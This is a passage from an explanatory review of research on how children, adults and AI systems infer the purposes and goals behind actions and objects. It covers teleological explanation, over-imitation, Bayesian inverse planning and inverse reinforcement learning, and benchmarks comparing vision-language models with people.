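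The weaker meaning fits the pointed rocks less well, because a child who says that rocks are pointed so that animals won't sit on them is explaining why they have that shape. The best explanation for that answer, and for the effect of time pressure, seems to be that people explain things by their purpose by default and that knowledge suppresses this default. Beliefs about a designer probably strengthen it in some people.

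### Schooling and culture

If people attribute purpose by default, they should do so even in very different cultures. Kelemen (2003) found this tendency in both British and American schoolchildren, but those cultures are similar. Rottman and colleagues (2017) therefore tested adults in China, where the state has encouraged atheism for decades. The Chinese adults also accepted more unwarranted purpose-based explanations when they had to answer quickly.

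Casler and Kelemen (2008), in *Developmental Continuity in Teleo-Functional Explanation*, studied Romani adults in Romania, many of whom had little or no schooling. Those with less schooling were more willing to say that sand is grainy so that the wind won't scatter it. This suggests that adults learn alternatives to such explanations rather than simply growing out of them.

People can also learn how nature works outside school. Quechua farmers in the Andes watch the star cluster called the Pleiades in June. If the stars look dim, the farmers expect little rain and plant their potatoes later. The method works because high cloud, which dims the stars, is more common in El Niño years, when the rains come late. The farmers use a reliable connection between stars and rain without thinking that the stars are for predicting rain. De Smedt and De Cruz add that nobody has yet compared purpose explanations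 systematically across cultures, so it is too early to call such explanations a universal default.

### Why beetles are brown

Biology teachers have long worried about purpose explanations. Kelemen (2012) says many misunderstandings of natural selection rest on the belief that organisms have their traits because those traits help them survive. Kampourakis (2020), in *Students' "teleological misconceptions" in evolution education*, replies that this belief can be correct. In his view, students go wrong when they treat organisms as if they were designed, not when they say what a trait is for.

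His example is a population of green and brown beetles living on brown ground. Some generations later, all the beetles are brown. One student might say that nature changed their colour to hide them from birds, another that the beetles changed because they needed to hide, and a third that birds ate the green beetles while brown ones survived and bred. All three could say that the beetles are brown "in order to hide", but only the third has described natural selection. There are brown beetles now because being brown hid earlier ones. This is essentially Millikan's account of proper function, applied to a colour.

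Robert Cummins objects that competing traits usually have the same function, so the function can't explain why one of them won. That is a good reason to make students describe the competition between green and brown beetles instead of stopping at "for hiding", but it doesn't make "for hiding" false. Kampourakis recommends finding out how students think a trait came about before deciding whether they have misunderstood it. This seems sensible, though his essay includes no classroom test of it. His argument also doesn't justify explaining the pointed rocks by a purpose, because rocks don't breed and so pointed ones have no descendants.

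### Purposes that movements don't show

The opposite mistake is to miss a real purpose. *From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment* (Uchiyama, 2026) uses the example of a person posting a letter. A visitor who mistook the postbox for a litter bin would think she was throwing the letter away. Considering what she believes or wants wouldn't help him much, because he doesn't know about the postal service.

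Some techniques work for reasons that even the people who use them don't understand. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how people in the Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid and leave the solids to stand for days. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so an observer who assumed that the cooks were working as efficiently as possible would conclude that the remaining steps had no purpose. But people who skip those steps can poison themselves over many years.

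An observer of a ritual may see no outcome at all. Adena Schachner and Susan Carey found in 2013 that when people can't explain deliberate movements by a result, they take the movements themselves to be the goal, as in a dance. This inference is often right, but it could lead an outsider to mistake the treatment of manioc for a ceremony, or to see a ceremony that binds a community together as a pointless dance.

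### The lamp and the blanket

Since people can't work out such purposes from movements alone, they must learn many of them from others, and children start early. In Gergely and colleagues' experiment, a woman used her forehead to turn on a lamp. When her hands were free, 69 per cent of infants copied her use of her forehead, compared with 21 per cent when she was holding a blanket. According to the theory of rational imitation, infants who saw that her hands were free reasoned that she could have used them, so she must have had some reason to use her head.

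Other researchers have found simpler explanations. Markus Paulus and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that the woman with free hands rested them on the table, as infants must do for support when they reach a lamp with their heads. They tested 95 infants in five versions of the experiment. The infants' copying depended more on whether they could match the woman's movement to one of their own than on whether her action was efficient.

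In 2012 Miriam Beisert and colleagues suggested that the blanket had simply distracted the infants. When they made the blanket less distracting and added a distraction to the version with free hands, they got the opposite of the original result. The lamp experiment therefore no longer strongly supports the idea that infants weigh up another person's reasons before copying her. The looking-time experiments with balls and barriers don't depend on the lamp experiment.

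### Copying useless steps

Children copy steps that they can see are useless, which psychologists call over-imitation. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward from a box. The demonstrator first pushed a stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing, and then used it to get the reward through a door at the front. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees and the children copied both steps. When it was transparent and the first step visibly did nothing, the chimpanzees tended to leave that step out, but the children kept doing it.

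Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil tried to stop children from copying an adult's unnecessary actions. They trained three- to five-year-olds to point out such actions and praised them for it, then told them to do only what was needed to open a new box. The children still copied the useless steps. The researchers concluded that children automatically assume an adult's deliberate actions on an unfamiliar object help to make it work. If so, the children were seeing a purpose where there was none, much as they do with rocks.

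But a child may also copy a step because she thinks it is part of how people do this activity. Stefanie Keupp and colleagues found that children protested when a puppet left out the useless step, as they might if it had broken the rules of a game. A child who copies for this reason needn't think the stick helps to open the box. Each explanation probably applies to some children, and copying alone doesn't show which.

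Over-imitation is a reasonable policy for anyone learning to prepare manioc, because it may protect them from cyanide. A child can't see what the extra washing does and would get no quick warning if she skipped it, whereas copying a useless step takes her only a few seconds. The same policy makes children look foolish when they copy unnecessary steps with a transparent box.

### Learning because somebody is teaching

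Csibra and Gergely explain some of this copying with a theory they call natural pedagogy. Adults often make eye contact, say the child's name or speak in a singsong voice to signal that they are teaching. According to the theory, infants respond by expecting to learn something general, such as how people use a kind of object, even if they can't see why that use works. In a later version of the lamp experiment, Király, Csibra and Gergely found that 14-month-olds copied the woman's use of her forehead only if she had first communicated with them.

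These signals can also mislead. József Topál and colleagues repeatedly hid a toy in one place while 10-month-olds watched, and then hid it in another. Infants this age often keep searching in the first place, and they did so far more often when the experimenter looked at them and talked to them while hiding the toy. Topál and colleagues think the infants mistook a hiding game for a lesson about where such toys belong. But eye contact and speech may simply have held the infants' attention on the adult, so the experiment doesn't establish that they expected a lesson. Either way, small children's judgements about what an action is for depend heavily on how adults present it.

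### How much there is to find

Uchiyama describes what people might do when they can't find the goal of an action. The visitor who sees the woman post her letter might copy her, which Uchiyama says turns the action itself into a goal, just as a child does when she copies a useless step. Or he might infer from his failure to understand that the world contains some mechanism he doesn't know about. Uchiyama calls the ability to do this theory of environment. Like theory of mind, it involves imagining possibilities, but the visitor imagines hidden facts about the postbox instead of hidden thoughts. He can check them only by exploring, for instance by posting a letter to himself.

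Exploring takes effort and is sometimes dangerous, so it helps to know whether a place has much to discover. Uchiyama calls the density of undiscovered goals in an environment its "teleological depth", and proposes that people judge it from what others around them do. A child who grows up among adults flicking switches, kneading dough and posting letters could infer that many odd movements have useful results, and that it is worth trying new movements of her own.

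The idea explains how a person can sensibly suspect a purpose without knowing what it is. But Uchiyama reports no experiment and doesn't say which social cues people rely on. A good test would be whether children explore a new object for longer after watching adults do several puzzling things. The same inference could mislead people, since a child who often sees useful but puzzling actions has some reason to expect that a pointed rock has a hidden use.

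### Finding purposes and supplying them

The mistakes about rocks might suggest that people project purposes onto the world instead of finding them there. Immanuel Kant held a version of this view about living things. According to De Smedt and De Cruz, he thought human minds can't help seeing plants and animals in terms of purposes, and that doing so helps people understand how the parts of an organism depend on one another. But he did not think this justified saying that nature really has purposes. He compared illusions of reason to the way the rising moon looks larger even to an astronomer who knows it isn't.

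A child who says that rocks are pointed to stop animals sitting on them is well described as projecting a purpose onto the rocks. Projection doesn't describe the case of the woman posting a letter, because she has a goal whether or not the visitor recognises it. He can find out what it is by asking her or by waiting to see the letter collected.

De Smedt and De Cruz object to calling even purpose-based answers about nature mistakes, since psychologists can't show that no god intended mountains to be there. That is a fair point about the limits of psychology, but a geologist can still show that a child is wrong about how a rock got its shape.

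People therefore sometimes recognise a real purpose and sometimes invent one, and the judgement can feel equally obvious either way. To tell the difference, they need independent evidence, such as who made the object, what earlier things of its kind did, or what the person was trying to achieve. The hurried scientist who agrees that the sun shines to nurture life has no such evidence, and she would probably notice its absence if she had a few more seconds.

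## Computing a goal from behaviour

Someone watching a person walk through a house can often tell where that person is heading before they get there. Inverse planning is a way to calculate such a goal. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) describes it as the reverse of planning, inferring a goal from a plan instead of producing a plan from a goal. The observer asks which goal would have led a sensible planner to act as this person did. Infants seem to expect efficient action by about their first birthday, and inverse planning makes that expectation part of a calculation.

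### A walk to the kettle

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. For goals, the rule is:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability the observer assigns to a goal before the person acts. P(actions | goal) is the likelihood, the probability of these actions if the person had that goal. P(goal | actions) is the posterior, the probability the observer assigns to the goal after seeing the actions. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". For each possible goal, the observer multiplies the likelihood by the prior, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

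To get the likelihood, the observer needs a theory of how people act. A common assumption is that people tend to choose actions that cost little, but don't always choose the cheapest:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

The cost is what it takes to reach the goal after that action, such as the number of steps left. exp is the exponential function, so the probability of an action falls steeply as its cost rises. The number β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks low-cost actions. If β is 0 she picks at random, and if β is very large she nearly always picks the one with the lowest cost.

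Suppose a woman reaches a fork in a corridor on her way to either the kettle or the bin. Going left would leave her 3 steps from the kettle and 5 from the bin, and going right would leave her 5 steps from the kettle and 3 from the bin. With β = 1, an action that leaves 3 steps to the goal has a weight of exp(−3), or about 0.050, and one that leaves 5 steps has a weight of exp(−5), or about 0.007. A woman who wants the kettle therefore goes left with probability 0.050 / (0.050 + 0.007), or about 0.88, and one who wants the bin goes left with probability 0.12.

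If the observer starts out thinking the two goals are equally likely and then sees the woman step left, the probability of the kettle rises to 0.88. A second, equally informative step raises it to 0.98. But if she is carrying a banana skin, the observer might start with a probability of only 0.1 for the kettle. One step left then gives 0.1 × 0.88 for the kettle and 0.9 × 0.12 for the bin, which become 0.45 and 0.55 when scaled to add up to 1. The bin is still slightly more likely, although she has turned away from it.

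| Prior for the kettle | β | Kettle after one step left | Kettle after two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.86 |

The observer's knowledge of what objects are for enters through the prior. She expects someone with a banana skin to head for the bin because she knows what bins are for, and she could not have learned that from the calculation.

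### Aliens in a maze

In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested whether people's judgements follow this kind of calculation. They showed people a dot moving round a grid with a wall in it, and asked which of three goals, marked A, B and C, it was heading for. They told participants that the dot was an intelligent alien that could not pass through walls.

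In some mazes the wall had a gap. One alien went round the end of the wall instead, and its latest steps led equally towards A and B. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B to be its goal, presumably because an alien that wanted B would have gone through the gap. A simple rule based only on the alien's latest move gave A and B about equal ratings.

Baker and colleagues compared this latest-move rule with three versions of inverse planning. The alien has a single fixed goal in the first, may switch goals in the second, and may stop somewhere on the way to its goal in the third. They ran two further experiments. In one, people saw a longer path and judged what the alien had been aiming for at an earlier point. In the other, people watched an alien reach its goal and predicted its route from a new starting place. The table shows how closely each model's answers correlated with people's,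 where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Model | Judging the goal during the walk | Judging it afterwards | Predicting a new route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal that may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In each experiment, one version of inverse planning matched people's judgements almost perfectly, but it wasn't always the same one. Baker and colleagues also found that the best value of β varied between experiments. Inverse planning therefore describes people's judgements very well once somebody has chosen the right kind of goal for the task, but how people make that choice themselves is a separate question.

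The latest-move rule did nearly as well as inverse planning in the first experiment, because most paths led fairly directly to one goal. It did badly at predicting new routes, a task in which people had to notice that an alien kept passing through the same square wherever it started. Many everyday actions may be more like the direct paths, and a watcher could correctly infer the goal of those without considering alternative plans.

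These correlations show that people's answers resemble the results of the calculation, though people might reach them by a quicker method. The experiments had only 16 to 23 participants each, and in two of the experiments the possible goals were labelled on the screen.

### How much she wants the tea

The number of steps to a goal doesn't show how much a person wants it. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that even young children assume that others weigh rewards against costs:

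utility = reward − cost

According to this theory, people expect an agent to choose the plan with the highest utility, and to do nothing if every plan's costs exceed its rewards. They then use Bayes' rule to infer the probable costs and rewards from the agent's choice. If the woman climbs three flights of stairs to the kettle, she probably wants tea more than someone who walks three steps to one, unless she finds stairs easy.

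Five-year-olds can reason this way. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues showed them a puppet that chose crackers when crackers and cookies were equally far away, but cookies when the cookies were closer. The puppet had chosen each food once, yet the children realised that it preferred crackers. In another experiment, one puppet preferred crackers and a second liked both foods equally. The crackers were on a high box and the cookies on a low one, and both puppets took the cookies. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, children picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb.

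Two-year-olds similarly took effort into account. They watched one puppet work a musical toy on the first try while another needed several attempts. When both puppets refused to help someone with the toy, the children judged the less competent puppet to be nicer, apparently because helping would have taken it more effort.

An earlier conference paper, also called *The naïve utility calculus*, found that a model inferring costs and rewards together fits people's judgements better than simple goal inference. The theory is about what people assume about one another, so it could be right even if people rarely weigh costs and rewards so neatly themselves, just as people can catch a ball using a crude idea of physics. But some of the infant evidence that Jara-Ettinger and colleagues cite for it is weak, including the disputed lamp experiment.

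### Films with a right answer

In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) made films in the style of Heider and Simmel's, except that the shapes' goals are known. They gave each of two simulated agents a goal and had a computer work out what the agents would do.

The two agents are trapezoids that move among walls in a scene with a coloured square in each corner. They differ in size and strength, can see only part of their surroundings, and can move circles if they are strong enough. There are 36 possible goals, such as getting the blue circle to the red square, reaching the other agent, or keeping it away from a corner. The agents may work together, pursue unrelated goals, compete to take the same circle to different places, or oppose each other, as when one chases and the other flees.

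Ying and colleagues made 500 of these animations, called PHASE, and asked 200 people to judge 100 of them. On average, participants identified 78 per cent of the goals correctly, compared with about 3 per cent expected from guessing. They correctly judged whether the agents were friendly, neutral or adversarial 89 per cent of the time. In a separate check, the most common answer was the correct goal in 97 per cent of cases, so people's mistakes seem to have been mostly individual rather than shared. People did about equally well with animations in which human players controlled the agents.

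*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) applied inverse planning to several agents, modelling how people tell that one agent is helping or hindering another. Ying and colleagues' model, SIMPLE, adds physics. It starts with 15 hypotheses about the agents' goals, relationship and strength. For each one, it plans what the agents would do and uses a physics engine, like those in video games, to simulate how everything would move. It then compares the simulated paths with those in the film. The likelihood of a hypothesis is exp(−β × distance), where the distance is the total gap between the two sets of positions. SIMPLE finds a stretch of the film where the simulation went wrong, uses it to propose a new hypothesis, and repeats this for six rounds.

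SIMPLE was more accurate overall than the other models. In three of the four kinds of scene, its accuracy at identifying goals did not differ reliably from people's. It was weakest when agents competed, with 59 per cent of goals correct against people's 76 per cent, though its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 41 to 77 per cent. In one of these scenes, both agents want to move the blue circle, and the green agent eventually steals it. SIMPLE wrongly classified the theft as an attempt to stop the red agent from getting the circle to its corner, which stealing the circle would also achieve.

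The researchers also tested two neural networks that answer directly from the animation, without simulating the agents' plans. One was SocialGNN, a 2023 network that they adapted and trained on PHASE. The other was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 vision-language model, meaning a neural network trained on text together with images or video. Neither reached human accuracy, and both did much worse on goals than on relationships. SIMPLE's answers correlated with people's at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships, while the alternatives' correlations were all below 0.6.

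SocialGNN never recognised the relationship between competing agents, whereas SIMPLE did so 91 per cent of the time. Two agents in a tug-of-war both stay attached to the same circle, so they move much like two agents carrying it together. The difference becomes clearer in a simulation, because agents with the same destination wouldn't pull against each other. These results don't cover vision-language models newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

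Physics seems to have mattered even when the agents ignored each other. A version of inverse planning without physics was good at recognising that such agents were neutral, but identified only 35 per cent of their goals. It could not infer, for instance, whether an agent was strong enough to push a circle to a corner.

SIMPLE had some advantages over the people it was compared with. Its simulator appears to be the one that produced the films, and it estimated the agents' strength with a small neural network trained on PHASE. Ying and colleagues' claim that SIMPLE needs no training is therefore slightly overstated. People had only a short tutorial and did better than SIMPLE on the hardest scenes.

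### Many goals for the same steps

Computer scientists face the same problem when they want a machine to learn a task by watching people. In reinforcement learning, a machine learns to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible, and a reward function sets how much each action earns in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. This can be more useful than copying the behaviour. If somebody moves the kettle, a robot that merely copies the woman's left turn will still turn left, while one that has learned what she wants can go to the kettle's new place.

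Inferring a reward function from behaviour is difficult because many reward functions explain the same behaviour, as the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 in one of the first papers on the method. If every action earns nothing, for example, then whatever the woman does is as good as any alternative. Doubling all the rewards also leaves the best action unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that rescaling rewards is harmless because it keeps the person's preferences in the same order. An observer can resolve some other ambiguities by watching a person who always acts perfectly in enough different settings.

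The example gave the woman at the fork only two possible goals. If a sink is beside the kettle, the same steps lead to both. An observer could move the kettle to another room and see whether she follows it. But that wouldn't show whether she is making tea for herself or for a guest, because she would follow the kettle in either case.

A more elaborate goal can fit a path more closely than a simple one. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone who strays slightly from the shortest way home. He may be stopping at the market, but an observer could invent a separate errand for every bend in his route. An observer using Bayes' rule can counter this by giving elaborate goals a lower prior probability. An errand then becomes plausible only if the detour is long, or if he keeps going to the same place from different starting points.

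### Mistakes and aims

So far the observer has assumed that people act fairly sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what she could learn without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and includes the person's biases and mistakes. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one can always choose a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the rewards are.

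In the kettle example, changing β from 1 to −1 reverses the conclusion. With β = −1, the woman tends to choose the action that takes her farther from her goal. After one step left, the probability that she wants the bin is 0.88, and after a second it is 0.98. Her steps are equally consistent with a competent walker who wants the kettle and a perverse one who wants the bin. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because even if she reaches the kettle and makes tea, the observer can still say that she was trying to avoid tea and consistently acted against that goal.

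A stranger possibility is that she has no aims and just tends to turn left here. Another is that she values turning left at this fork for its own sake.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation won't rule these out, however contrived they seem. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that could write it out. A planner and a reward function must together contain enough information to produce the woman's behaviour, so they can't be much simpler than the behaviour. "She wants nothing and does this anyway" adds almost nothing to a description of the behaviour, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. A realistic account of her aims, forgetfulness and bad habits is longer. The perverse explanation is hardly longer than the realistic one, because it only adds a minus sign to the rewards and another to the planner.

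Part of this argument is informal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and nobody has settled which languages are reasonable. Still, it is hard to see how a preference for short programs could rule out two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about a person's rewards or planner, which can't be inferred from behaviour alone. They compare this with David Hume's claim that what ought to be doesn't follow from what is. The comparison is a little strained, since what a person wants is a fact about her. But a machine that tries to serve people by watching them still needs assumptions of this kind, including in an assistance game, where it earns rewards for satisfying a person's goal without being told what the goal is.

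### What observers take for granted

People often agree about what others want, and even about when others are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as a sign that people share assumptions of the kind they describe. The most important of these assumptions may be that people usually do things that help them get what they want, which rules out β = −1.

Baker and colleagues suggest that observers also assume that longer routes take more effort and that actions usually have their intended effects. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues add that people normally treat actions as burdens and outcomes as rewards. An observer therefore first supposes that the woman is walking to get tea. If that can't explain what she does, the observer considers whether she just enjoys walking. Observers also know a lot about kettles and people, including that few people want to stand next to a kettle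 for its own sake.

Sometimes the observer must first decide whether there is a goal at all. *Towards Computational Models of Intention Detection and Intention Prediction* (Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka, 2013) treats this as a separate step, and judges how intentional a series of actions is by how efficient it is. Its models closely matched people's judgements in experiments with more than 140 participants, including a version of Meltzoff's experiment with failed actions. The paper deliberately leaves out actions such as dancing and waving, where the movement itself is the goal. Its method for predicting goals also can't recognise the goal of staying a fixed distance behind another person, because that goal has no end point.

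It is harder to infer the goal of a person who keeps making the same mistake. The formula with β treats mistakes as random, so they should matter less as the observer sees more actions. But suppose the woman wants tea and thinks the kettle is still in the room on the right, where the bin now stands. After she takes two steps right, the formula gives the bin a probability of 0.98 as her goal. Owain Evans and colleagues have shown that systematic mistakes can mislead models of this kind, and have built models that infer particular biases along with a person's preferences.

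The man at the cabinet raises the same problem. The maze models assume that an agent knows the layout of its surroundings, so they would have to treat his collisions as random errors. A model that allowed for mistaken beliefs would have to infer his belief and goal together, but many combinations of the two could explain the same movements.

### Finding goals to compare

Even with the right assumptions, an observer needs some goals to compare. The kettle example has only two. If two agents could each have any of the 36 goals in PHASE, there would be 1,296 combinations, even before considering the agents' relationship or strength. SIMPLE avoids trying them all by starting with goals that the agents have reached or moved towards. It is still slow, because it simulates many hypotheses over several rounds, and its planner runs 1,000 smaller simulations to choose a movement.

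Ying and colleagues accept that people probably don't do this slow calculation when they quickly understand a scene. They suggest training a neural network on its results, so that the network can give similar answers without repeating the search.

Household tasks are harder, because nobody can list every goal in advance. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, built a system that lets a robot learn a task from one to three demonstrations. A vision-language model proposes goals the demonstrator might have and writes each one as a short computer program. A planning system then scores how sensible the demonstration would have been for each goal, and the vision-language model uses the scores to improve its proposals. The vision-language model largely serves as the prior, because it proposes goals that people are likely to have, and the planning system approximates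 the likelihood.

Suppose the demonstrator moves a mug to a coaster and keeps it upright all the way. The goal "put the mug on the coaster" explains where the mug ends up. But if few of the easy ways of moving a mug would happen to keep it upright, keeping it upright was probably part of the aim. The system checks this by simulating many ways of putting the mug on the coaster and counting how many also keep it upright.

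Zandonati and colleagues first tested the system on simulated tasks in which the robot had to rearrange coloured shapes. After three demonstrations, it succeeded in new scenes 59 per cent of the time on tasks about where to put things, compared with 22 per cent when the vision-language model worked without the planner's scores. On tasks with more complicated rules, such as moving the circles if there is a triangle and the boxes if there isn't, it succeeded 24 per cent of the time with the scores and 14 per cent without them.

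Zandonati and colleagues then had a real robot arm learn four longer tidying and sorting tasks. After one demonstration, the system identified the demonstrator's intent in three of the four tasks. After three demonstrations, 57 per cent of its plans for new scenes would have achieved the aim, compared with 10 per cent without the planner's scores. Identifying the intent was therefore very useful, but it was not enough to complete the tasks reliably, because the arm sometimes missed or dropped things.

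Most models also simplify by treating an agent as a point without a body. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) presents GenEA, a model that plans with simulated arms or legs and includes gravity. The probability of a plan is proportional to exp(−κ × E), where κ (kappa) plays the same role as β and E is the energy of the movements. GenEA can therefore infer that someone may be picking up one block so that the blocks resting on it fall into place.

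Sixty people watched an agent make a first move with some blocks and judged which of two arrangements it was trying to build. In other trials they saw the finished arrangement and judged which of two first moves had led to it. GenEA's answers correlated with theirs at 0.88, a closer match than simple rules, a planner without gravity or OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.0 from 2025 achieved. People also tended to answer faster when GenEA favoured one option more strongly. This is some evidence that people weigh the options in a similar way to GenEA, which matching answers alone can't show. But every trial offered only two options, so the experiment reveals little about how people come up with possible goals.

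## How well trained models read goals from actions

Inverse planning can recognise goals because its designers built in the assumption that people plan. Most current AI systems have no such component, so any ability they have to recognise goals comes from training on huge collections of text, pictures and video. Researchers have tested this ability with versions of infant experiments, silent cartoons, everyday videos and a word game.

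### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turned findings about infants into five tasks for machines. In each task, a simple shape, called the agent, moves round a grid in eight short scenes. The ninth scene has two versions, one of which should be more surprising. One task is Woodward's reaching test with the agent in place of the hand. After the agent has gone to the same object eight times, the two objects swap places, and going to the other object should be more surprising. A network is correct if its largest prediction error is higher for the surprising version, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

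Gandhi and colleagues trained three networks on thousands of simpler animations. One predicted the next frame of the video, and the other two predicted the agent's next movement.

| What an observer should expect | Three networks, 2021 | Bayesian model, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent goes to its favourite object, wherever that is | 26–48% | 99.7% |
| A new agent may have a different favourite | 48–50% | 99.2% |
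| An agent takes the other object only if it can't reach its favourite | 74–82% | 99.7% |
| An agent fetches a key only if a barrier blocks its way | 67–80% | 98.5% |
| An agent takes an efficient path, unless it has been inefficient before | 83–89% | 96.0% |

Some of the networks' better scores came from simple rules. Two of them usually predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object, and the third learned where the agent went instead of what it went for. All three were good at finding short paths, but two predicted a short path even for an agent that had been making pointless detours. In the key task, when there was no barrier, a network could answer correctly just by predicting that the agent would go straight to its object. When the answer depended on whether a barrier was actually in the way, the networks scored only 47 to 63 per cent.

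Infants had passed similar tests, though usually with more lifelike scenes. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (Treger and Ullman, 2025) describes a 2023 study in which Gala Stojnić and colleagues compared infants with networks directly. The infants expected agents to go to particular objects, while the networks often predicted that they would go to particular places.

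*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) largely solved the benchmark with inverse planning. Over the first eight scenes, the model estimates which object each agent prefers and how efficiently it moves, using the same number β as in the kettle example. It rates the ninth scene implausible if the scene sharply changes these estimates or is very improbable for some other reason.

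Unlike the networks, this model received the exact contents of each scene instead of video, and its planner had the rules for keys and barriers built in. Its success shows that inverse planning is enough for these tasks, but leaves open whether a network could learn to do them from examples.

### Vision-language models and Woodward's task

Vision-language models have learned from far more material than the 2021 networks. In a revision of their paper that includes models from 2026, Treger and Ullman gave eight vision-language models a version of Woodward's task. In half the videos, a living actor, such as a girl or a dog, moves to one of two objects. In the other half, a pendulum knocks a lifeless thing, such as a ball, towards one of them. The objects then swap places, and the viewer chooses which of two pictures is more likely to come next. Treger and Ullman counted an answer as correct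 if the living actor went to the same object as before, or if the lifeless thing repeated its earlier path.

They also tested 200 adults, each of whom saw one video. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Viewer | Living actor | Lifeless actor | Sum of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults | 75 | 81 | 156 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85 | 88 | 173 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 90 | 153 |
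| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 58 | 142 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 94 | 131 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 50 | 103 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48 | 49 | 97 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 60 | 95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41 | 47 | 88 |

When asked directly, the models told living actors from lifeless ones 98 per cent of the time, but Treger and Ullman conclude that most failed to use this distinction to predict behaviour. They say that six of the eight models scored between 35 and 53 per cent with living actors, though their results show five.

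The conclusion seems too strong for the better models. A model that ignored whether the actor was alive would follow the object equally often in both kinds of video, so its two scores would add up to about 100. The bottom four models in the table fit this pattern, but the top four have totals well above 100. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, predicted a repeated path 94 per cent of the time for lifeless things, but only 63 per cent of the time for living actors. It distinguished between the two, though it still predicted a repeated path too often for living actors.

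The answer counted as correct for living actors is also partly a convention. A girl who has just been to the cake may well want to look at the bag next, and a quarter of the adults chose the picture in which she does.

In a separate experiment, Treger and Ullman trained networks on a similar task. Networks given a label for whether each actor was alive learned the task perfectly from 320 examples, while those without the label reached about 80 per cent. The label initially had no meaning to the networks, but it divided the task into two easy rules. Much of the difficulty may therefore lie in discovering that some things have goals and others don't.

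### Triangles that coax and mock

In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (August 2026), Zhang, Sun and colleagues gave nine leading models two tests from psychology. One test uses 12 silent cartoons of two triangles, in the tradition of Heider and Simmel's film. In four of the clips, one triangle acts on the other's thoughts or feelings, for example by persuading, mocking or deceiving it. In another four, one triangle only chases or follows the other, and in the remaining four they drift at random.

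The models described each clip in their own words. Three other language models then scored how much intention each description attributed to the triangles, from 0 to 5, and how well it fitted the clip, from 0 to 3. For the clips about persuasion, mockery and deception, the nine models averaged 2.31 for intention, compared with 4.3 for typical adults in an earlier study. They averaged 0.94 for fit, compared with the adults' 1.7. Every model's intention score was well below the adult average, ranging from 1.0 for Grok 4.3 to 3.1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

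Autistic adults in the human study averaged 2.9 for intention and 0.5 for fit. All nine models scored closer to those averages than to those of typical adults. Zhang and colleagues say this comparison is purely descriptive and is not a diagnosis of the models.

The models did better with simple goals. On the chasing and following clips, their combined scores for intention and fit were fairly close to those of typical adults. Even one-year-olds seem to recognise chasing, whereas coaxing involves trying to change what another agent wants. The figure of 2.31 is therefore evidence that the models have trouble with goals that concern another mind, but much weaker evidence that they have trouble with goals in general.

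The format may also have put the models at a disadvantage. The adults in the earlier study had watched the animations move, but the models saw only 16 frames from each clip of about 20 seconds, arranged as a grid in one picture. When the frames were not numbered, none of the nine models attributed the most intention to the coaxing and mocking clips, less to the chases and the least to the random movement. When the frames were numbered in order, five models did, although the average score for coaxing and mocking hardly changed.

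Nobody checked the scoring models' scores against human ratings of the same descriptions. The models' scores had agreed closely with human scores on 14 published examples, which is some reassurance. The models were also told what each clip was meant to show, as the human raters were in the original research.

### The block behind the partition

Zhang and colleagues' other test shows a model a table with three blocks. A figure called the director stands on the far side, and a partition hides one block from the director's view. If the hidden block is the largest and the director says "move the largest block", the director presumably means the larger of the other two.

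The models were right 71 per cent of the time about which blocks the director could see. When asked in a separate prompt which block to move, they chose correctly only 12 per cent of the time and chose the hidden block 78 per cent of the time. Seven of the nine models got none of the 12 scenes right, while Gemini 3.0 Pro got all 12.

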